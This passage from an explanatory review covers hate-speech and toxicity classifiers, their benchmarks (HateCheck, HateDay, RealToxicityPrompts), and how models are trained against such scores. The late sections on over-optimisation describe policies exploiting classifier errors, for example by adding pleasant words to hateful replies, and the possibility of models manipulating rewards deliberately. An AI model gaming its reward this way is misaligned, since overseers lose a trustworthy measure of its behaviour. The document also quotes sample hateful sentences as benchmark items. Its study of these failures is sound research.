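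The other remedy was to have the model make a first decision, answer specific questions about the evidence and then decide again. On another task, this raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The initial recall was so low mainly because the model's scores were too extreme to allow a sensible threshold.

Liu and colleagues don't name the three policies they tested or report results for implicit hate. Their method suits implicit hate detection because it rewards careful application of a written rule, but it isn't known whether it helps with an allusion like the one about bubble tea.

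### How far different systems disagree

A sentence's score can depend as much on the system as on the text. Fasching and Lelkes generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining group names, insults and calls to action. Average scores for these sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2.

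Some of this spread comes from differences of scale. OpenAI's moderation service appears to flag texts that score above 0.40 and Mistral's those above 0.63, so a score of 0.5 counts as hateful on OpenAI's service but not on Mistral's. Some of it also reflects differences in which groups the services protect. OpenAI's service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.81 and those about "woke people" 0.42, while Mistral's gave both more than 0.94. Most definitions of hate speech treat religion as a protected characteristic, but not being woke. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so a platform that puts its own policy in the prompt might see less disagreement.

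Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00 to positive sentences of the type "All [slur] are great people" with slurs against Black people, while OpenAI's service gave them scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Any sensible threshold would turn these scores into opposite verdicts. *xList-Hate* (2026) also reports that language models often classify the same content very differently, although prompting makes them less dependent on the quirks of one dataset. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, the labels from one small model, Ministral 8B, often differed from the human labels on 70% or more of the posts in a dataset.

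A single model can be inconsistent too. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that verdicts can flip when the prompt changes the speaker's linguistic identity, though larger models were more robust. When Ren and colleagues swapped the target group in sentences from Latent Hatred, GPT-3.5's scores had an average variance between 0.11 and 0.12. Their corrective prompt reduced the variance to about 0.00007, but it also told the model to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in turn, and the variance of those three numbers is also about 0.00007.

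### Which part of the gap has closed

In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asks the public for evidence on how language models compare at scale with existing classifiers and human reviewers. The board expects benefits such as fewer wrongful removals, but warns that language models also struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

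The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* lists some examples from CyberWell (2026), an organisation that monitors antisemitism online. They include a juice box emoji that stands for "Jews" because the words sound alike, and praise for "the half moustache guy" under a news report about murdered embassy workers. These posts got past automated filters in general, so they don't prove that a current language model would miss them. A model that knows the code could probably catch the emoji, but the second example is hard to judge without the news report above it.

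The gap has largely closed for short statements that need no outside context. GPT-3.5 could already handle most of ToxiGen, which the commercial services handled badly. The gap has only narrowed for text from real hate groups. The best system in the FAID comparison was right about 70% of the time on Latent Hatred, and GPT-4 alone didn't beat a good encoder. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 are well behind today's models, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

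These scores also have a limit that no model can overcome, because the crowd workers who labelled Latent Hatred often disagreed. Some of the remaining 30% must therefore be disputes about the label. A similar problem arises with *SoftHateBench* (2026), which tests models on hostile arguments that stay within a platform's rules. Becker and colleagues report that many systems that detect open hate fail on it. But if a text complies with the policy, a model that allows it has applied the policy correctly, and the platform would need to change the rule before a better model could help.

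## How benchmarks measure detection, and where they mislead

A toxicity classifier's benchmark score depends as much on the test as on the classifier. Researchers test on part of a labelled dataset held out from training, on short sentences written to check one ability at a time, or on a random sample of real posts. A classifier can score almost perfectly on the short sentences and still flag many harmless tweets for moderators. In toxicity benchmarks for language models, a classifier does the grading, so its mistakes become part of the result.

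### Held-out data

Most researchers split a labelled dataset at random, train the classifier on the larger part and test it on the rest. The classifier can't have memorised the test texts, because it never saw them during training. But both parts come from the same source, search and raters, so a shortcut that works on the training data also works on the test data.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) shows how a held-out score can hide large differences in a classifier's accuracy on sentences about different groups. The researchers fine-tuned one version of BERT on each of two Twitter datasets, keeping back a tenth of each dataset for testing. The two versions had F1 scores, averaged over hateful and harmless tweets, of 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100. The researchers then gave both versions the same test sentences with different groups inserted. The first version classified 35%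 of the sentences about women and 71% of those about disabled people correctly, while the second classified 52% and 37% correctly.

Many studies do not test for such gaps. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 30.4% (17) fully addressed implicit hate, and 35.7% (20) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report on fairness. What counts as "fully" depends on the reviewers' criteria, and a study of spelling tricks need not cover implicit hate. Still, readers of most of these papers cannot tell how well the classifier would handle the comment about the spoons.

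### HateCheck: one ability at a time

HateCheck tests hate speech classifiers the way software engineers often test programs, one function at a time, using inputs for which the right output is known. Röttger and colleagues collected 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, of which 18 concern hateful sentences and 11 concern harmless ones that resemble them. They left out humour because people don't agree on when a joke is hateful.

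The team wrote most of the sentences as templates and filled them with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five people checked each sentence. After the team removed the templates that had caused disagreement, 3,728 sentences remained, averaging about nine words each. The table shows the share of sentences that each of three classifiers got right on eight of the tests. The BERT column gives results for the first of the two versions above, and SiftNinja is a commercial filter.

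| Test | Example | Right answer | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate [group]." | Hateful | 88.6% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Implicit derogation | "[Group] belong in a zoo." | Hateful | 71.4% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Negated positive statement | "[Group] lives do not matter." | Hateful | 85.0% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Swapped letters | "I haet [group]." | Hateful | 69.9% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
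| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | Harmless | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]." | Harmless | 20.6% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Counter-speech with a quotation | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Harmless | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Reclaimed slur | A slur used by a member of the group | Harmless | 39.5% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

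In a December 2020 test, Perspective's identity attack score got only 5 of the 133 negated sentences right. The score was evidently raised by a group's name near a word like "die", and the "no" hardly changed it. SiftNinja got most of the harmless sentences right, but only because it flagged almost nothing.

The overall accuracy is hard to interpret because a program that flagged every sentence would score 68.8%, the share of sentences that are hateful. Perspective scored 76.6%, and both versions of BERT scored below 64%.

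Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a HateCheck test only shows that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. For example, Perspective got 85% of the implicit derogation sentences right, but in the 2024 audit of commercial services it missed 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. HateCheck's sample sentences name the group and mention a zoo or a wish to die, which gives a classifier clear cues.

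A bad benchmark score can also exaggerate how often a classifier fails in practice. Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of HateCheck's counter-speech that quotes hate speech, but only about a fifth of the experts' replies that Gligorić and colleagues collected. This is probably because every HateCheck sentence of this type repeats an openly hateful phrase, which real replies often don't. Different versions of Perspective may also explain part of the difference. HateCheck is useful for finding the kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong, but it doesn't measure how often people write them.

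Other teams have extended the method to more languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, and leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies the tests to Southeast Asia. In its tests, fine-tuning on social media posts improved every model's precision, but performance fell in Malay, Thai and Indonesian.

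HateCheck is still in use. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes a HateCheck audit of four current language models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The test sentences have been public for years, so these models may have been trained on them, and a high score would then mean less than it did in 2020.

### What happens when hate is rare

Suppose a site receives 100,000 posts, of which 700 are hateful. A classifier with a recall of 80% catches 560 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 99,300 harmless posts, it produces 4,965 false alarms. Its precision is 560 / (560 + 4,965), or about 10%, so about nine in ten flagged posts are harmless.

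The same classifier would look far better on a typical test set. Here recall stays at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 5%, and only the share of hateful posts changes:

| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts caught per 100,000 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 0.7% | 560 | 4,965 | 10% |

To raise precision to 50% on the real site without losing recall, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to below 0.6%. A test set with a few hundred harmless texts can barely measure a rate that low.

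High accuracy can hide a classifier's failure to detect hate when few posts are hateful. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4o judged 133 posts from the social network Bluesky, three of them hateful. It classified 130 correctly, an accuracy of 97.7%, but found only one of the three hateful posts. The other post it flagged was satire mocking Islamophobic reasoning.

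### HateDay: a random sample of real tweets

The figure of 0.7% comes from HateDay, a dataset of 240,000 tweets that Tonneau and colleagues built to measure how classifiers perform on ordinary posts. They started with nearly all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where most tweets are in English. The share of hateful tweets ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were more common, from 2.5 times as frequent as hateful ones in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

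The team tested classifiers that were available in August 2024:

- Perspective, using its identity attack score
- up to five of the most downloaded hate speech classifiers for each language or country on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models
- two small general language models, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Aya 23 8B, which the team prompted to answer "hateful" or "non-hateful"

They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which OpenAI also reports for its moderation model. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the posts from highest score to lowest and goes down the list, noting at each hateful post what share of the posts so far are hateful. The average of these shares is the average precision. If the only two hateful posts rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%.

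Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck and its multilingual versions, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful posts, which is about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. The classifiers therefore scored about 13 times the chance level on HateDay's real tweets, while their 87.2% on HateCheck was only about 1.3 times chance. The drop in average precision overstates how much worse their ranking became, but it does reflect the difficulty for a moderator, who has to work through the posts ranked highest.

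The English results show that the choice of test can also change which classifier looks best:

| Classifier | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 52.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| BERTweet classifier | 38.2% | 82.2% | 9.0% |
| DeHateBERT | 48.7% | 75.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 88.5% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa trained on DynaHate | 55.3% | 98.7% | 4.2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 36.1% | 87.4% | 3.5% |
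| BERT trained on HateXplain | 47.2% | 74.3% | 2.5% |
| IMSyPP classifier | 21.7% | 65.9% | 0.6% |

The paper also reports a figure of 58.9% for Perspective on academic datasets. The classifier trained on DynaHate scored highest on HateCheck, at 98.7%, while the BERTweet classifier scored only 82.2%. On the real tweets in HateDay, however, the DynaHate classifier's average precision was less than half the BERTweet classifier's. Only about 0.4% of the English tweets in HateDay are hateful, so the margins of error are wide, and the margins for these two classifiers just overlap. Still, anyone choosing a moderation tool by its HateCheck score would have had little reason to pick the BERTweet classifier, which did better on tweets.

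Tonneau and colleagues' conclusion that trained classifiers beat prompted language models may be right for models of the size they tested, but their test put the language models at a disadvantage. They asked each model about each tweet three times and scored the tweet by the share of "hateful" answers, so only four scores were possible and many tweets tied. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* avoids this problem by reporting precision and recall for the yes-or-no answers of a newer model, GPT-5.1.

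Offensive tweets that attacked no group and neutral tweets both lowered average precision by ranking high. The offensive ones took up almost a third of the top 50 places in the average ranking. Some of the neutral ones near the top quoted hate to object to it, and others were replies that might have been hateful in a conversation the raters couldn't see.

Part of the gap also comes from definitions. HateDay counts attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate, and these attacks made up 66% of all hate in its German data. Academic datasets cover politics much less, and a classifier built to detect attacks based on race or religion could reasonably give that tweet a low score.

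Average precision correlated strongly (0.76) with how closely the groups covered by academic datasets matched the groups people attacked on Twitter. It did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data. These results are suggestive at best, because they cover only 12 languages and countries. Perspective did best on tweets from India, where religious hate was common, with an average precision of 42.9%. But India also had the most hate, which by itself raises average precision.

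Tonneau and colleagues then worked out how much human review a platform would need if moderators checked everything the classifier flagged. The share of all posts to review is

recall × share of posts that are hateful / precision.

For the invented site above, this is 0.8 × 0.007 / 0.101, or about 5.5%. With the best classifier for each language or country, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate in HateDay. In English, 10% is 5.1 million tweets a day. If moderators reviewed only 1%, they would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most of the samples.

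HateDay covers one day on one platform in 2022, and its Kenyan sample has only 31 hateful tweets. Platforms also have private classifiers, user reports and account histories, so their own systems may do better, but they don't publish the figures needed to check this.

### RealToxicityPrompts: a classifier as the grader

Researchers usually can't pay people to read everything a language model writes in a test, so Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to score the text in *RealToxicityPrompts*. To make the prompts, they scored sentences from web pages with Perspective, picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, from 0–0.25 to 0.75–1, and kept the first half of each sentence. A language model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores the continuations.

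The benchmark has two main measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, toxicity probability was 0.87 with toxic prompts and 0.50 with non-toxic ones.

The second figure can be high even when few continuations are toxic, because the model gets 25 attempts at each prompt. If each continuation has a probability *p* of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic continuation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^25, which reaches 0.50 when *p* is only 2.7%. This calculation is rough because the real risk varies between prompts, but it shows why a result from this benchmark means little without the number of attempts.

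Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to select the prompts, sort them into toxic and non-toxic, and score the results. They knew it had biases, so three of the researchers checked its scores by hand. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web texts and 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. The difference could be due to chance in samples this small, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a benchmark of machine-written text. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation omits, according to Hartmann and colleagues. This doesn't affect texts of only 20 tokens, but hate in the third paragraph of a chatbot's answer would not change the score.

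The benchmark is still in use. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, again uses GPT-2 to continue the prompts and Perspective to score the continuations, though the study lists implicit toxicity among the things Perspective detects poorly.

### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) tested how this affected published results by rescoring old texts with the newer version.

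Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in 2023 cut the number of prompts rated toxic from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% drop, though their counts give 46%. Of the roughly 25,000 full sentences that had scored 0.75 or more in 2020, only about 5,000 still scored that high in 2023. The newer scores may well be more accurate, but a researcher who compares a new model's score with one published in 2020 is comparing results from two different scales.

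They also rescored HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that compared 37 language models, partly on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. HELM was less than six months old at the time. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models to a different rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The ranking looks less stable than the scores, since fewer than two percentage points separated 17th place from 34th after the rescoring. The least toxic models mostly kept their ranks.

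Research on making models less toxic had a worse problem. The paper on one method, UDDIA, reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but rescoring the same text gave 23.6%. UDDIA's developers had copied competing methods' scores from an older paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than before.

Rescoring only part of the data still distorts the results. Many researchers scored new continuations but kept the published prompt labels. This left thousands of prompts in the "toxic" group that the newer version of Perspective would have rated harmless. Milder prompts tend to produce milder continuations, so the models appeared safer than they would have with updated labels.

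Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the generated text with the date it was scored, and rescore everything whenever they compare methods. For benchmarks such as HELM, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of control texts each time a model is added. Neither kind of rescoring will be possible with Perspective once Jigsaw closes it. Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective scores from May to August 2026. It includes the date each text was scored but not the model version, because Perspective never provided it.

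### One tool that labels, filters and grades

Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 compare Perspective with other systems and 18 critique it. The rest use it as a measuring tool, 50 for social science and the others for filtering training data or evaluating language models. One researcher sorted the papers by hand, and the team checked the results against GPT-5-mini, which agreed 80% of the time.

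Their main concern is the use of the same tool for several of these jobs. Perspective's scores provide the labels for a dataset or determine which texts stay in it, developers train a model on that dataset, and then they use Perspective to evaluate the model.

Perspective gave the African American English sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95. A filter built on that score removes such sentences from the training data, so the model learns to avoid them, and when Perspective grades the model, their absence counts as an improvement. The comment about the spoons from an earlier section would probably get a low score. It would then pass the filter, and the model could learn to write similar comments, which Perspective wouldn't penalize. Both mistakes improve the model's grade, and only a person or an independent classifier could reveal them.

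RealToxicityPrompts contains an early example of using one classifier both to choose training text and to measure the result. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on web text that Perspective had scored as non-toxic, one of the most effective methods they tested. With non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability measured by Perspective fell from 0.48 to 0.23. GPT-2 very probably did become less abusive, since Perspective is good at detecting open abuse. But the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from avoiding harmless words that Perspective scores as toxic.

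Large language models can create a similar loop. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 16,524 machine-written texts because labelling them all by hand was not feasible. People checked 900 of the labels and agreed with 87.6% of them. The team then used the labels to compare several detectors, including two from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5-mini. If OpenAI's detectors make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini, those mistakes are scored as correct, and other detectors are marked wrong for classifying the same texts correctly.

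Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for the loop is based on qualitative evidence and their literature search. They haven't measured how much the loop distorts results. The mechanism is hard to dispute, but a developer who filters with one tool and evaluates with another would largely avoid the loop.

### What a successor would need

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a replacement, five technical and five about how people run it.

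| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version behind every result |
| Validity | A stated definition, with the conditions under which it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and published results for each language |
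| Independence | Open-source software outside any company's control, and no tool that both labels training data and grades the resulting model |
| Transparency | Public model weights, training data and labelling instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition developed with the communities affected, including their disagreements |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with a public record of what changed |
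| Sustainability | Several funders, so that the service survives if one leaves |

They judge that no available classifier meets both of the first two criteria. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name developers use for it. Guard models let users write their own definition in the prompt, but then the prompt also needs a version number, which few researchers record.

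Some of the requirements conflict. A tool that considers the speaker's identity could treat reclaimed slurs more fairly, but someone would have to collect and store that information about people who are already frequent targets of abuse. Publishing details about the raters raises a similar privacy problem.

The review is a position paper and doesn't build or test anything that meets its requirements, or estimate the cost. It also points out that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, including evidence of its biases, while competitors that published less haven't received the same scrutiny. The requirements mostly reflect researchers' priorities, and the people whom a new definition of toxicity would affect most have yet to comment on them.

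Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions, labelling guidelines and remaining score distributions before the service closes. There is a precedent for handing over a research tool instead of closing it. Meta started Dynabench, a platform where people write test examples to fool language models, and in 2022 transferred it to MLCommons, a non-profit that maintains AI benchmarks.

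## Training a language model against a classifier

Developers can use a toxicity score to change what a language model writes as well as to measure it. They use it to decide which texts the model learns from, which of several replies the user sees, which word comes next, or which replies training makes more likely. In each case, the classifier's errors affect the result.

Suppose someone asks a model, "What do you think about immigrants moving to our town?", and the model writes four replies. The classifier scores for these replies are invented, but they follow the error patterns described in earlier sections.

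| | Reply | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| A | "They're vermin. Keep them out." | 0.95 |
| B | "They're always welcome at our table. We just count the spoons afterwards." | 0.05 |
| C | "Most come for work, so the town may need more housing." | 0.10 |
| D | "Anyone who calls immigrants thieves is telling a stupid lie." | 0.60 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the open abuse (A) and the counter-speech (D) but keep the implicit hate (B). A system that showed the user only the lowest-scoring reply would show B.

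### Filtering, choosing and steering

Filtering happens before training. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective to score C4, a large collection of web pages, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the pages that scored below a threshold. Their strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the pages. Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or more, so Perspective had rated nearly everything this filter removed as probably harmless.

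Best-of-*n* sampling uses a classifier without training the model. The model writes *n* replies, the classifier scores them, and the user gets the one with the lowest toxicity score. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four replies, stopping early if one scored below 0.01. They chose among the replies with their own classifier, trained on Civil Comments, so that they could evaluate the results with a separate one, Perspective.

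Steering acts while the model is writing. A language model gives every candidate for the next word a raw number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable word. Reward-augmented decoding, which Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, set out to speed up, changes the logits of the likeliest candidates:

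new logit = old logit + *w* × reward.

The reward comes from a second model, which predicts from the words so far how good the finished text will be, and *w* sets how strongly the reward steers the output. If two equally likely words have rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, setting *w* to 5 makes the first e^4, or about 55, times as likely as the second. The original method runs the reward model once for every candidate word. Troshin and colleagues trained a version that scores all the candidates in one run, and it reduced toxicity about as well.

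Welbl and colleagues tested an older steering method, PPLM, which adjusts the model's activations until a small classifier applied to them predicts less toxicity. The table gives the toxicity probability from RealToxicityPrompts, again with 25 continuations per prompt, scored by Perspective.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training text filtered at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
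| Training text filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Best of up to four | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Filtering at 0.05 and best of up to four | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Choosing among four samples reduced toxicity more than the strictest filter did, and it needed no retraining. But it takes more compute when generating replies, because the model may have to write each one up to four times.

### The objective in reinforcement learning

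Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so a single reply is enough afterwards. The usual objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the policy π's reply, and *r* is the reward, for instance 1 − *p*, where *p* is the toxicity score. E is the average over prompts and replies. π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from it. KL is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the replies that the policy now writes. A reply that has become twice as likely contributes log 2, or 0.69.

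The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, a policy could earn a nearly perfect reward by answering every question with "Have a lovely day!" The starting model would almost never write that, so a policy that did would receive a large penalty.

To follow one update, suppose the policy can write only replies A to D, each with a starting probability of 25%. Their rewards are 0.05, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The GRPO formula given earlier turns these rewards into advantages. The update then adds a quarter of each reply's advantage to its logit, which is a far bigger step than a real update would take.

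| | Reward | Advantage | Probability after one update | Best possible at β = 0.4 | Best possible at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (open abuse) | 0.05 | −1.41 | 17% | 5% | 0.01% |
| B (implicit hate) | 0.95 | +1.01 | 31% | 45% | 62% |
| C (harmless) | 0.90 | +0.87 | 30% | 39% | 38% |
| D (counter-speech) | 0.40 | −0.47 | 22% | 11% | 0.3% |

The average reward rises from 0.575 to 0.66. The KL after this update is about 0.03, so at β = 0.4 the penalty is only 0.01, much smaller than the gain in reward, and the update is well worth making. Training can continue until the policy reaches the best balance between reward and drift, where each reply's probability is proportional to π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*/β). The last two columns come from this formula.

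Open abuse almost disappears, as intended. But the comment about the spoons gains the most, because it has the lowest score. Counter-speech loses more than half its share. A smaller β makes this worse. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.05 between the scores of B and C, which might be noise, makes B 1.6 times as likely as C.

### One classifier for the reward and another for the result

Faal and colleagues made an early attempt to keep the policy from picking up a classifier's bias against identity terms. They trained a reward model with shared layers on several toxicity-labelling tasks at once, using Jigsaw's Civil Comments data. The policy was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

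For each prompt, they compared the reward for a sampled continuation with the reward for one in which the policy always picked its most likely next word. If the sampled continuation scored higher, training made it more likely. A KL penalty helped keep the policy's text fluent. They report less toxicity than with earlier methods, including on prompts that mention gender, race or religion. The evidence comes from automatic metrics, so it can't rule out errors that the metrics share with the reward model.

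Researchers still use much the same arrangement. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both train GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2021, to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In both, the reward comes from a RoBERTa encoder trained on DynaHate. To check the result, a reference classifier, which is kept out of the reward, then scores the trained model's text, as in the Qwen Team's experiment with Qwen3Guard.

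Both papers, which share an author, are about choosing better training data, and toxicity is only one of their test cases. They are evidence that researchers still use the set-up as a standard experiment, but they provide little evidence about how companies train their products.

Liu and colleagues use the classifier's raw score (logit) for "not hate" as the reward instead of a probability. With a reward of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of hate, improving a reply from *p* = 0.01 to 0.001 raises the reward by only 0.009. The gap between the classifier's two logits grows by 2.3 over the same range, so a reward based on logits can keep encouraging the language model to change text that was already harmless.

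In both papers, the reference classifier comes from a toolkit for Danish, although the prompts are in English. Its scores for English text need checking before they count as independent evidence. Hu and colleagues report that their gains also hold under three other toxicity judges, which largely answers the objection in their case. Liu and colleagues did compare fluency, variety and repetition at equal toxicity, which is useful because a policy can also lower its toxicity score by writing nonsense.

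### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward but the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. A toxicity classifier learns from human-written comments. Early in the language model's training, its replies still resemble ordinary text, and differences in score mostly reflect real differences in toxicity. Later updates push the model towards whatever scores lowest, including text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, for which the scores are little better than guesses.

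A classifier's errors on unusual text don't average out during training. The policy learns to write more of the text that the classifier wrongly scores as low in toxicity, and stops writing the text that it wrongly scores as high. In the 2024 audit of commercial services, pleasant words such as "lucky" lowered the toxicity scores of hateful texts. A policy trained against a classifier with that weakness could learn to add pleasant words to its replies, including the hateful ones.

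Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) measured the effect for reward models that predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of replies instead. The team trained smaller "proxy" models on most of those labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

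The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL between the policy and the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. Roughly, *a* is how fast the true quality improves at first and *b* is how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and the other curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). For best-of-*n*, the KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.64 for four samples and about 10 for 60,000. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.2, the gold score would peak at a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples per prompt, and more samples than that would make the chosen reply worse on average.

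Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They explain its two constants by two kinds of error. If the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, picking high scorers partly picks lucky noise. When quality and noise have equal variance, each point gained on the proxy brings half a point of quality. This slows progress but can't reverse it, at least for well-behaved noise. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy producing text unlike the proxy's training data.

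Larger proxies and more labels delayed or reduced the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the proxies did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, but the team tested only these two sizes.

The KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, but at any given KL the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The team warns that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds for toxicity rewards, a developer can't rely on the penalty to make a poor classifier safe, and still has to use human ratings or a reference classifier to find the peak.

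Gao and colleagues also considered the effect of stopping at intervals to label the policy's latest text and train a new proxy on it. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculated that *k* such rounds add *b* × *d* × log *k* to the final gold score. For a toxicity classifier, this would mean having people label the policy's recent text instead of continuing to rely on old forum comments.

Later work has extended the curve to methods that train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also describes these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A quadratic curve in *d* fits about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall in quality is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact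 shape. Correcting for the length of replies did not eliminate overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of labelled data. This matters for implicit hate because labels are scarce.

None of these curves came from a toxicity classifier, so a developer can't use their numbers to decide when to stop training. Gao and colleagues also expected that their laws might no longer hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately. Their GPT-3-era policies were not that capable.

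### What people found when the scores fell

Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate continuations from each of their detoxified models, with 300 samples per model and at least three raters per sample. The raters also found that the interventions reduced toxicity, and models with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings too. Optimising against a classifier reduces the kind of toxicity it can detect.

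After the strongest interventions, raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. As toxic texts become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what the classifier flags, just as they do on a site with little hate. Pushing the score down further would then mostly teach the model to avoid harmless text.

Much of that harmless text was about minorities. Of the continuations by the model trained with the strictest filter that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

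The team also measured how well the filtered models predicted text by and about different groups, using the loss per token, which is higher when predictions are worse. The strictest filter raised the loss on ordinary web text to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third of the size. Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

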